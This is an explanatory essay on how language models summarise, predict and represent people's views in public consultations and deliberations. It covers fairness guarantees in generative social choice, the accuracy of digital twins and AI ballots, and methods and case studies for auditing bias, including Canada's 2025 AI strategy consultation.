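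In general, the guarantee fails if the model can read at most (*n*/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*) people at a time, which is 20 × 0.8 = 16 in this case. If it could read 20, the procedure could in principle try every set of 20, but 100 people form about 5 × 10²⁰ such sets. Reading slightly more people doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 people and ten statements, a model that reads 1,250 at a time would still need more than 10³⁵ generation queries in the worst case.

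Fish and colleagues call these cases contrived, and they are probably right, because people who like one statement about privacy, for example, tend to like others. If opinions have limited complexity in a certain mathematical sense, the model can read a random sample in each round and still produce a fair list with high probability. The sample size doesn't depend on how many people take part, which is encouraging for a national consultation, but it grows with the fourth power of the number of statements. For five statements that factor is 625, and the formula multiplies it by further terms and an unspecified constant, so the theorem doesn't show that a small sample is enough.

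### What if the predictions are wrong?

The original guarantee also assumes that the model's answers are perfect. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) works out how much of the guarantee still holds when the answers are inexact. The paper also lets statements vary in length. The organiser sets a total number of words, and each group can claim a share in proportion to its size. If 100 people share 200 words, a group of 20 can claim a 40-word statement.

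Their theorem describes the model's mistakes with four numbers:

| Error parameter | What it measures | Value for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-prediction error (*β*) | The most by which any prediction differs from the person's real approval | 0 |
| Generation error (*δ*) | How far below the requested approval level supporters may rate the new statement | 0 |
| Support factor (*γ*) | The new statement's supporters, as a share of the most that any statement could have won | 1 |
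| Length factor (*μ*) | The share of the permitted length within which the model effectively searches | 1 |

Boehmer and colleagues included the length factor because GPT-4o often wrote much less than the word limit allowed. With these errors, the guarantee weakens in two ways:

loss in approval = 2*β* + *δ*

size of group protected = usual size ÷ (*γ* × *μ*).

Suppose approval runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, the prediction error is 0.1 and the generation error is 0.05. If 20 people would all rate some other statement at 0.8 or more, an exact model guarantees that at least one of them has a statement they rate at 0.8 or more. With the inexact model, the guaranteed rating drops by 2 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25, to 0.55. If the support factor is 0.9 and the length factor is 0.8, the smallest group the theorem covers also grows from 20 to 28 people, which is 20 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8) rounded up.

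The prediction error counts twice because the model can underestimate approval of one statement and overestimate approval of another. In the example, the best statement for the group is worth 0.8 to its members, but the model writes one worth 0.75. The model then predicts their approval at only 0.65, so the procedure may pass the statement over until it has lowered its threshold to 0.65. By then, the procedure may have matched a member of the group to a different statement because the model predicted 0.65 for that too. If that prediction was 0.1 too high, the member's real approval is 0.55.

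Keeping this guarantee requires a slower procedure that tries every possible length and approval level. You can run it without knowing how large the errors are, but you need to know their size to determine how strong the guarantee is.

Boehmer and colleagues proved that no procedure relying on equally inaccurate answers can guarantee a loss smaller than 2*β* + *δ*. In their proof, the model's statements suit some people and not others, but its predictions are the same for everyone. With the numbers above, each statement could be worth 0.2 to the people it suits and 0 to the rest, while the model predicts 0.1 for all of them. Every prediction is within the permitted error, but the predictions don't show who is satisfied. A group large enough to deserve a statement can therefore end up with 0 when a better statement would have given its members 0.25. To improve the guarantee, organisers need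 a more accurate model or votes from the people themselves.

Typical results may be much better than the worst case. In simulations with 60 people and five issues, the slower procedure always produced a fair list when the model made no errors. With small errors of all four kinds, 45 of 100 lists broke the exact condition, but on average by much less than the theorem allows. However, the simulated predictions were as likely to be too high as too low, so the simulations tested noise rather than model bias. This was also true of a harsher version in which every prediction was wrong by the maximum amount.

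### Where bias can still get in

The theorem covers bias as well as noise, because it limits the size of every error, whatever its direction. But that limit has to hold even for the person whose views the model predicts least accurately. Suppose the predictions are off by at most 0.1 for 95 people and by up to 0.4 for the other five. The permitted loss depends on the larger error, so it is 2 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.85. On a scale from 0 to 1, that makes the guarantee almost worthless, even though the average error is small.

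A consistent mistake about one kind of person could remove a view from the list. Suppose 20 people share Ruth's opinion and would give 6 to "Don't nag, but make sure somebody knows" but only 3 to "Respect the decision and don't lecture". Because they all dislike nagging, the model wrongly predicts that ten of them would give the second statement a 6. The procedure may then match those ten to the second statement in the first round. The other ten are too few to get their preferred statement onto the list, while ten people who do want the assistant to respect the decision stay in the pool and count towards another statement.

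Even a perfect model can bias the list, because many different lists can be fair. If two statements would be equally popular, Fish and colleagues' definition lets the model return either. A model that always chose the one that emphasised independence more would shift the list without breaking the guarantee. Larger errors allow more bias, since more lists fall within the permitted loss. Hafid and colleagues point out that a fair list can also contain near-duplicates. They propose an additional rule favouring statements with different supporters, which would narrow the model's choice.

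People also approve the model's wording, and their approval counts toward the guarantee even if they were responding to polished or vague prose. The model's predictions can add to this problem. Boehmer and colleagues noticed that models tended to predict higher approval for short, generic statements, a systematic error. They corrected for it by taking points off statements that omitted details of the person's opinion.

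For important decisions, Fish and colleagues advise organisers to "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the finished list and on one another's statements, and organisers would adopt the list only if those votes revealed no ignored group. If the list failed, organisers could choose a fair one from the statements people had voted on. This replaces predictions with real votes, but in a group of 100, each person might have to judge more than 100 statements. The votes also can't reveal a better statement that neither the model nor any participant wrote.

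### How well can a model predict one person's approval?

Fish and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could predict 100 Americans' opinions about abortion. Participants answered open questions and rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") for how well each captured their view. GPT-4o predicted each rating from the person's answers and their other four ratings. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

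The original procedure relies on the order, so that is a good result. The 2025 theorem, though, depends on the largest error, which must be at least as big as the average. If no prediction were wrong by more than 0.93, the permitted loss would already be 1.86 points before any generation error. If one were wrong by 2, the loss would be 4 points. People who could have had a statement that captured their view "exceptionally" might all get one that captured it only "moderately".

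The finished list did well in practice. A second sample of 100 Americans rated the five statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". The figure was 78 for five statements that GPT-4o wrote in one go, so the procedure's advantage was modest. The researchers also used each list to look for groups that the other had ignored. The largest group that their own list ignored was five people, who gave the top rating to a statement that favoured criminalising abortion in all cases. Five is far below the 20 needed to break the guarantee, so a list can meet this standard and still leave out a group of that size.

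Boehmer and colleagues' system, PROSE, needs only ordinary text about each person. They tried it on drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from the Bowling Green Polis conversation. For Bowling Green, they checked PROSE's list against 100 alternative statements, and 5% of these revealed a group that the list ignored, compared with 13% for a list that GPT-4o wrote directly. No participant rated these lists. GPT-4o also supplied the "true" approval scores, using a different prompt from the one in PROSE. The scores from the two prompts correlated relatively weakly, so at least one set must often be a poor guide to what people think.

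A model's accuracy also depends on how much information it has about the person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises an experiment by Park and colleagues, who built "digital twins", models that answer new questions as particular people would. They adjusted the accuracy scores to allow for people not always repeating their own answers. On a general social survey, the twins scored 0.83 when based on an interview and 0.74 when based only on demographic details. In economic games they scored 0.66. A model can therefore predict Ruth's answers fairly well by treating her as a typical retired bus driver, but it would miss the ways she differs from one.

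Organising the same information better seems to help only a little. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) sorted people's earlier survey answers into their background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate things. This improved accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points compared with giving the model the raw answers.

Predictions were much worse in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs?* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025), which used the opinions of 5,775 people on a debating website to test how well nine small models could predict whether someone agreed or disagreed with a proposition. With no information about the person, the models averaged 50.5 on a 100-point accuracy score, close to chance. Adding demographic details and the person's earlier opinions raised the average to only 57.8, and the best model reached 63.5.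 Larger models would probably do better.

Religious beliefs were the easiest to predict. People's earlier opinions were little more useful than demographics for predicting their views on politics, but much more useful on subjects such as travel and cars. On some subjects, models were less accurate when given both kinds of information than when given only one. A model can also push someone into a familiar category. In the published example, a 23-year-old man had described himself as agnostic, but the model based its prediction on his "established atheism".

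Such mistakes are harder to allow for when they are more common for some people than for others. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins' accuracy differed systematically between demographic groups, even when the twins had extensive information about each person. To guarantee fairness, organisers would have to measure the error separately for each group and use the worst figure, and even that could hide individuals whose values the model predicts badly.

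### Could a model vote for someone who stays away?

Some researchers have studied letting a model use these predictions to cast ballots for people who don't vote. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) compared AI ballots with real ones from US national elections and from a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on how to spend part of the city's budget. They gave each model a voter's demographic details, political interests and, for Aarau, preferences about types of project.

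The study compared ballots by counting how often they agreed on pairs of options. In the US elections, where voters had two choices, the AI ballots matched people's 84.5% of the time. In Aarau, where voters had many projects to choose from, the figure was 28% for a trial ballot in a survey and only 5.7% for the real vote. The models were also less consistent than people. When the ballot format changed, people's preferences stayed the same about 97% of the time, and the models' stayed the same between 71% and 76% of the time.

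The AI and human results matched much more closely overall than on individual ballots, particularly under proportional voting rules. The usual rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. The method of equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget, which can go only to projects they voted for. Under equal shares and another proportional rule, the AI and human results matched by 69.9% on average, 31.6% higher than under the usual rule. Equal shares funds more projects, which makes a match more likely, but its advantage was still 22.8% when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

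Majumdar and colleagues conclude that proportional rules can withstand some of the models' errors. Part of the reason is that cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so they tend to win no matter who votes. When the researchers removed 80% of the voters without replacing them with AI ballots, 84% of the winning projects still won. This stability protects the result from a model's mistakes, but it also means a similar result with AI ballots is weak evidence that the model represented anybody accurately.

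Proportional rules can limit a consistent bias without removing it. Suppose models vote on behalf of 126 absent voters out of 252, and wrongly favour parks on 30 of those ballots. Under equal shares, those 30 ballots account for 30/252, or about 12%, of the budget. That is better than having them determine which large project wins, but parks could still get money that the absent voters would have spent on something else.

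The case for AI ballots was strongest for people who seemed likely to abstain because they had little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. When models voted for 94 of the 126 people with low political engagement, they undid up to 50% more of the damage from abstention than when they voted for people chosen at random. The models were worse at predicting the votes of people who participate actively.

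But the "abstainers" in this test had voted. The researchers selected them by their survey answers and withheld their ballots so that they could check the models' votes against them. Real abstainers may differ from these people, and most won't have filled in a survey about their preferences. Removing the project preferences caused the largest fall in accuracy, 18.1%. A conventional statistical model also did slightly better than the language models. Majumdar and colleagues say that they don't advocate replacing people who choose to abstain, and that AI representation should aim to bring them back to voting so that it is no longer needed. The language models they used are now old, so the accuracy figures may be out of date, but a more accurate model would still be voting for people who hadn't asked it to.

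### Could it deliberate for them?

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents represent users with their permission. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent interviews a user, stores what it learns as a "memory", and then joins discussions while the user is away. The agent writes an opinion for the user, ranks the proposed group statements and can add one of its own. A voting rule picks the winning statement. By the time of the report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

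If Ruth told her agent about her brother, it might later join a discussion of medical privacy that she had never heard of. Low and colleagues found signs that the opinions agents write in such discussions reflect the model as well as the user. They scored how similar the opinions within each discussion were, where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike.

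Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete one may already have more distinctive views. Similarly worded opinions can also differ in substance. Still, we would expect this pattern if the model uses its own usual answer where it lacks information about people.

Low and colleagues also compared ways of writing the group statement. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 read each user's profile and opinion and judged which represented that user better, an ordinary summary or a statement from a prompt that asked for specific proposals. Given the same users, opinions and statements, GPT preferred the specific statement in 26% of the cases where its answer didn't depend on the order of the two, and Claude did so in 87%. An organiser would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which statement represented people better, depending on the model used. The test covered only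 ten discussions, and nobody asked the users which statement they thought represented them better.

Users can correct anything their agent has written, but of 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. The site sends a weekly email about one of the agent's recent actions. A model chooses the action by comparing recent actions with the agent's memory of the user, so this check can't detect anything missing from that memory. If Ruth corrects a mistake in the memory, only her agent's future opinions will change, and she would have to find and correct the earlier ones herself.

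Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort a group's decision while making participation look broad. They also raise a problem that better predictions wouldn't solve. If Ruth's agent reads the arguments while she is at home, it can report what she thought before the discussion, but she hasn't heard the arguments that might have changed her mind.

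## How can an outsider find the bias?

Ruth can correct what an agent writes for her, but she can't tell from one entry whether the model leans the same way with everybody. An outside auditor, such as a researcher or a journalist, can look for bias by comparing the original statements with the result. Some of the most useful tests also require access to the organisers' tool, because the auditor needs to change the input and see how the output changes.

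### Running the same statements again

The simplest test is to run the same statements again with a different model, prompt or order, repeating each version enough times to tell a consistent difference from noise. Changing one thing at a time helps to locate the cause.

A result that stays the same when one model replaces another is much less informative than one that changes, because the models may share a leaning. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested often leaned the same way when they rewrote posts. Every model tested in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* represented minority opinions less well, so replacing one with another would not have revealed the loss. *DOCKET* (2026) compared models' comments on proposed US regulations with people's. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims but 16% of people's, and only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on experience.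 Writing comments is a different task from summarising them, but if models also emphasised procedural points when summarising, several models could all produce summaries that left out people's experiences.

Researchers who combine models' answers have the same problem. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes a system that decides when to overturn a majority vote among models. It uses a conventional statistical classifier for the final decision, partly because another language model might share the voting models' mistakes.

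High accuracy scores don't rule out bias either. *When Models Disagree* (2026) uses 1,260 public comments on a US food assistance rule to argue that such scores can make an analysis look valid when nobody has checked how well it represents the comments.

### A mirrored test

An auditor can test a single model for bias by reversing people's statements. Suppose 100 people say whether an AI assistant should tell a relative when someone stops taking their medication, with 60 in favour and 40 against. The auditor writes the opposite of every statement, so "Tell a relative, even if the patient objects" becomes "Keep it private, even if a relative objects". The reversed set has 40 in favour and 60 against.

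The tool summarises both sets, and the auditor measures how much of each summary presents the case for telling. If the tool treats the two sides alike, its treatment of supporters in one set should match its treatment of opponents in the other, so the two shares should add up to 100%. Half of any excess is the lean:

lean = (share in original + share in mirrored set − 100%) ÷ 2.

These invented results show why the auditor needs both runs:

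| Tool | Case for telling: original set | Case for telling: mirrored set | Lean towards telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0 points |
| B | 68% | 48% | 8 points |
| C | 75% | 25% | 0 points |

Tool B gives the case for telling a weight 8 points above its share of the statements, whichever side is larger. Tool C exaggerates the majority, whichever side that is, which is also a fault. Someone who saw only the original set would have thought C was more biased towards telling than B.

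The shares will vary from run to run. If their standard deviation is 6 points, running each set 20 times estimates the lean with a standard error of about 1 point. That is precise enough to detect B's lean, but not a lean of 1 point.

The hard part of this test is writing fair opposites. "Stopping some pills suddenly is dangerous" is true and its opposite is false, so a model could have a good reason to treat them differently. The test works better with statements about what people value. The auditor also has to check that the opposites are as natural and detailed as the originals, especially if a model writes them.

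Another version uses only people's own words. The auditor draws 60 supporting statements and 40 opposing ones, then 40 supporting and 60 opposing. However, an apparent lean could come from one side writing longer or clearer answers. The reversed-story test for moral graphs applies the same idea to pairs of values.

### Planting views and tracing claims

Auditors can also add statements whose meaning they already know. For example, they could take 900 real answers and add 50 in favor of telling a relative and 50 in favor of keeping the matter private. They would then compare the tool's counts for each view with and without the additions. If the first count rises by 45 and the second by 30, the tool found 90% of the added answers for one view and only 60% for the other. Repeating the test with a view planted in 1%, 5% and 20% of answers would show how common it must be before it appears in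 the summary.

Testing the tool with invented answers avoids a weakness of the human-labelled sample, in which readers may disagree about what an answer means. But invented answers are often clearer than real ones, so the tool may do better on them. Borrowing answers from a similar consultation would reduce this problem. The answers also need to be worded differently from one another, or the tool may discard them as duplicates.

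Tracing requires no new statements. For each claim in the result, the auditor looks for statements that support it and statements that contradict it. This can expose an invented claim, or a claim of agreement where people disagreed. To find omissions, the auditor also has to take a random sample of statements and look for each one in the result.

Participants can catch mistakes that nobody else could find in the text, such as a wrong guess about who Ruth thought ought to know. Organisers could show people the result, ask what is missing or wrong, and count the corrections in each direction. If 30 people want more emphasis on safety and five want more on independence, the result may lean too far towards independence, although people who reply may differ from those who don't. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, one of Beth Simone Noveck's standards for AI-assisted consultation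 is that participants can contest how they are represented.

### An audit of Canada's AI consultation

In October 2025, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, asked the public 26 questions about a national AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organisations sent over 64,600 answers. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the ministry used a commercial survey tool, and models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sorted the answers into themes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages to ensure that at least 90% of classifications succeeded. The report's drafters then used the output, with parts "paraphrased or taken directly". ISED describes the result as "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

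Outsiders could check that claim because ISED also published the answers. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared the answers on two topics with the official six-sentence summaries. "Participatory provenance" is Mahajan's term for tracking what happens to each person's contribution when the answers are summarized.

Mahajan combined each person's answers on a topic into one response and removed those that were very short, in French, duplicated or off topic. This left 5,253 responses across the two topics. The paper's abstract calls them respondents, but 2,392 people answered on both topics, so the responses came from 2,861 people.

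Mahajan then compared embeddings of the responses and the summary sentences to calculate

coverage of a response = its highest similarity to any of the six summary sentences.

If a response has similarities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to the six sentences, its coverage is 0.6, the highest of the six. Only the closest match counts, because nobody expects every sentence to reflect one person's view.

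For comparison, Mahajan replaced the official summary with six randomly chosen responses, recalculated everyone's coverage, and repeated this 2,000 times. Mahajan counted a response as "excluded" if its coverage under the official summary was more than one standard deviation below the average.

| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,496 | 2,757 |
| Average coverage by official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
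| Average coverage by six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Official summary compared with random | −9.1% | −8.0% |
| Responses classed as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |

Mahajan also had software group similar responses, which produced nine groups for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o-mini named the groups after reading ten typical responses from each. Exclusion varied enormously among them:

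| Group of responses | Topic | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology implementation | Education | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 34.5% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | Trust | 33.0% |
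| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 0.7% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 0.0% |
| Workforce skills for digital economy | Education | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries gave a false impression of consensus by leaving out people who were critical of AI.

### How much of the finding survives?

The comparison with random responses is weaker evidence against the official sentences than it seems, because people's responses resemble one another in style as well as content. They use everyday language and often answer several questions at once, while the official sentences are short and written in policy prose. A long, informal response could therefore be more similar to other responses than an official sentence is, even if both expressed the same view. *DOCKET* checked for a related problem in its own comparison, because longer comments contain more claims and therefore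 have more chances to match.

Mahajan also describes a comparison that would adjust for style, but reports no result from it. Asking several people to write six-sentence summaries of the same responses would be even more useful. If their summaries also scored about 0.51, the low coverage would come from condensing thousands of responses into six sentences, whether a person or a model did it.

The statistical evidence also looks weaker than the paper suggests. Both official summaries scored about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. If the random scores followed a bell curve, just under 2% of random sets would score that low, but Mahajan reports a probability below 0.1%. On a second measure, which compares the whole spread of responses with the whole summary, the official summaries were only 1.6 and 0.8 standard deviations worse than the random average, and many random sets would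 do that badly.

We can learn almost nothing about the summaries from the overall exclusion rates, because the threshold depends on the average. About 16% of any bell curve lies more than one standard deviation below its average. If a better summary raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the threshold would rise by 0.2 too, and the same people would count as excluded. The rates of 16.9% and 15.3% are close to what Mahajan's definition would produce for almost any summary.

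The differences between groups are more informative. Something other than criticism of AI must be affecting the scores, because although the two worst-covered groups were both critical, "Scepticism towards AI in education" was almost fully covered. The published totals leave room for only about ten excluded responses among the 415 in "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness", so that group was almost fully covered too. Half of "Trust through transparency and regulation" counted as excluded, even though the official summary begins "Public trust in AI hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance".

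Writing style may be part of the explanation. Shorter responses had lower coverage, and responses with more assertive wording had higher coverage. Of the people who answered on both topics, 154 counted as excluded on both, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan suggests that AI summaries may consistently leave out some people, but we would also expect this result if the scoring method consistently gave low scores to some ways of writing. The same people may also have rejected AI on both topics.

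The scores also depend on the embedding model. Mahajan tried two others, and 86–91% of the time they gave the same result as the original on whether a response was excluded. Agreement was high partly because most responses were never close to exclusion. If each model excluded about 16% of responses, only about half to three-quarters of those excluded by one would also be excluded by another. The same groups still tended to do worst, so the pattern across groups is more reliable than any individual's score. Mahajan accepts that low coverage is a reason to investigate, not proof of exclusion. A summary could fairly turn "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement" and still get only a moderate score.

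Mahajan also compared key phrases in the summaries with those in participants' responses. About 77% of the education summary's phrases appeared in the responses, but only 13% of participants' phrases appeared in the summary. For the trust summary, the figures were 83% and 18%. Mahajan considers this gap inconsistent with compressing the responses in good faith. But software extracted 30 phrases from each summary and more than 2,200 from the responses to each topic, so any short summary would have a large gap. If each summary phrase could match only one participant phrase, a summary could match at most about 1.3% of participants' phrases. The published figures must therefore count looser matches, which makes them hard to interpret.

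Reading the education summary gives better evidence of a loss. It begins by saying that respondents "had a clear view" that Canada needs both broad digital literacy and advanced AI expertise. Yet 560 of the 2,496 responses, or 22%, were in the two groups that GPT-4o-mini labelled as opposing AI or criticising educational technology. The summary mentions concerns about jobs, the environment and "cognitive dependency", but not that some people opposed using AI in education. The trust summary is better because it says that many people were strongly sceptical of generative AI. A later page of the official report also says that stakeholders were divided, but Mahajan compared each topic only with its own six-sentence summary.

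Even if the education summary misrepresented people, we can't tell whether the models were responsible. A model might have left out the opposition, a reviewer might have merged it with milder concerns, or an official might have preferred a sentence that suited the government's plans. Mahajan attributes the gap to the way language models summarise varied opinions, but the study has no model-only draft or human-only summary for comparison. To find the cause, an auditor would need the models' output before staff edited it.

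### An illusion of consensus?

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, made a similar criticism of another part of the same report. ISED had also used AI to analyse 32 papers from its expert task force. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) describes how he gave those papers to ChatGPT and Perplexity and compared their summaries with the government's. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. Geist found that the official summary largely hid this disagreement and presented trust as a goal everyone shared.

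His method is a quick version of the rerun test, so it can't show which summary is right. He also asked for "areas of disagreement", and a model given that instruction would naturally report more disagreement than one asked for common themes. The difference between the summaries could therefore come from the prompts, the models or the government's editing.

Jaxson Khan, a former ISED adviser who had looked through some of the papers, reports in BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that the experts often agreed about what was wrong but not about what to do. His account is close to what Geist found and gives it some support. Anyone who doubts it can read the papers.

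### Comparing a model with human moderators

Unlike the Canadian audit, an audit of Stanford deliberations includes a human comparison. In these events, people discuss an issue in small groups and propose questions for a panel of experts. The panel has time for only a few, so a moderator chooses which to ask. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the chosen questions represented the participants. The team included Ariel Procaccia, who also worked on generative social choice.

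The study covered 12 sessions on American political reform, AI chatbots and AI agents. Its score is based on justified representation. The study estimated how much a participant would value a question by measuring its similarity to the question that participant had proposed, again using embeddings. A participant's value for a list is their highest value for any question on it.

A group counts as neglected if every member would value some other participant's question more than any of them values the chosen list. The score is then

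score = size of the largest neglected group ÷ (number of participants ÷ number of questions chosen).

A lower score is better, and a score above 1 means that the list neglected a group large enough to deserve a question. One session had 57 participants and eight questions, so a group of about seven people was large enough to deserve one. The moderator's list neglected a group of six, for a score of 0.84.

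De and colleagues compared the moderators' lists with random lists and with lists from two other methods. One was an optimisation program that picked the set of participants' questions with the best possible score. The other was GPT-4o, which read all the proposals and wrote new questions. The researchers ran it 100 times with the proposals in different orders.

| How the list was made | Range of scores | Sessions with a score above 1 |
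|---|---|---|
| Random choice (average) | 1.08–1.46 | 12 of 12 |
| Moderator | 0.74–2.23 | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4o (average of 100 runs) | 0.55–1.05 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-4o (best of 100 runs) | 0.28–0.58 | 0 of 12 |
| Extracted from participants' questions | 0.24–0.53 | 0 of 12 |

GPT-4o's average was better than the moderator's score in 10 of the 12 sessions, though two of those differences were tiny. In the moderators' worst session, which had 293 participants, the chosen list neglected a group of about 60, when 27 would have been enough to deserve a question. So a model may represent people imperfectly but can still do it at least as well as a human.

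The best GPT-4o list beat the extracted one in three sessions, tied in three and did worse in six. Extraction won in all four of the larger sessions, which had 164 to 293 participants. Extraction also keeps people's own words, which makes the choice easier to explain to them. But the researchers chose both the extracted lists and the best GPT-4o lists with the same score they used to compare them, so both had an advantage over the moderators. The extracted lists still passed when they scored them with other embedding models.

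Nobody checked the embeddings' predictions by asking participants which questions they valued. Two questions about the cost of a voting reform could have similar embeddings even if one person hoped to show that the reform was affordable and the other that it was wasteful. Moderators may also have had good reasons for their choices, such as preferring questions that the experts could answer. One extracted question was how to "change the system to benefit all Americans", which may be close to many people's concerns but would be hard for an expert to answer usefully.

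The score also doesn't measure every kind of model bias. GPT-4o could word every question to favour reform and still pass, as long as the questions covered the right subjects. Since organisers can generate 100 lists, they could also pick the passing list they liked best. Publishing the selection rule before generating any lists would limit that freedom.

### What organisers need to publish

Auditors in Canada could have done little without the public's original answers. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa says that publishing those answers made Geist's critique possible, and argues that publishing such material promptly should be standard government practice. But auditors need more than the original answers.

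| What organisers publish | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|
| Original statements | Look for omissions and repeat the analysis with another model |
| Prompts, settings and exact model versions | Repeat the organisers' own analysis, then run mirrored and planted tests |
| Themes, labels and drafts from each step | Find where a view disappeared |
| Human changes to those outputs | Separate the model's influence from that of staff |

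ISED named its models, but not always the exact version. BetaKit noted that ISED didn't explain its prompts or workflow, how it judged the 90% success rate, or how many people held each view. For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, BetaKit counted keywords in the published answers and asked how ISED had weighted them. The minister's office pointed to the public summary and the data, but didn't comment on the weighting.

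Organisers need to save the outputs from each step as they go, because a company may withdraw or change a model before anyone audits the result. With only the prompt, an auditor could still look for loaded instructions but could not repeat the original run.

Publishing everything would put participants' privacy at risk. Anthropic released its 1,250 interviews with professionals in anonymised form. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI tools with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, and in some cases identified the person interviewed. *AgentDoxx* (2026) later searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities, so the researchers couldn't confirm how many matches were right.

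Removing names from an interview is not enough to make it anonymous, because the details that are useful to an auditor can also identify people. Ruth's comment about her brother might identify both of them to someone who knows the family, and her brother never agreed to take part.

Some demands for transparency would add to the risk without helping an audit. Global News reports that a Canadian MP proposed making the ministry hand over the names of everyone who had sent a submission. The committee postponed its decision. Names might help to expose an organised campaign, but an auditor can run every test described here without them.

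A partial solution is to publish the audit's results without the text. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), an audit of how the US Environmental Protection Agency responds to public comments, released its samples with only the comments' official reference numbers. Other researchers can use these numbers to look up the comments on a government website. That wouldn't work for private interviews, because other researchers couldn't look them up.

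For those, organisers could let approved auditors read the statements on a secure system and publish only counts and test results. Organisers would need to tell participants about this before they answered. They could still publish the prompts, settings and model versions, after checking that the prompts didn't quote anyone. Anybody could then run mirrored and planted tests on invented statements, without seeing participants' words. If those tests showed a bias, the approved auditors could check whether it had also affected the real answers.
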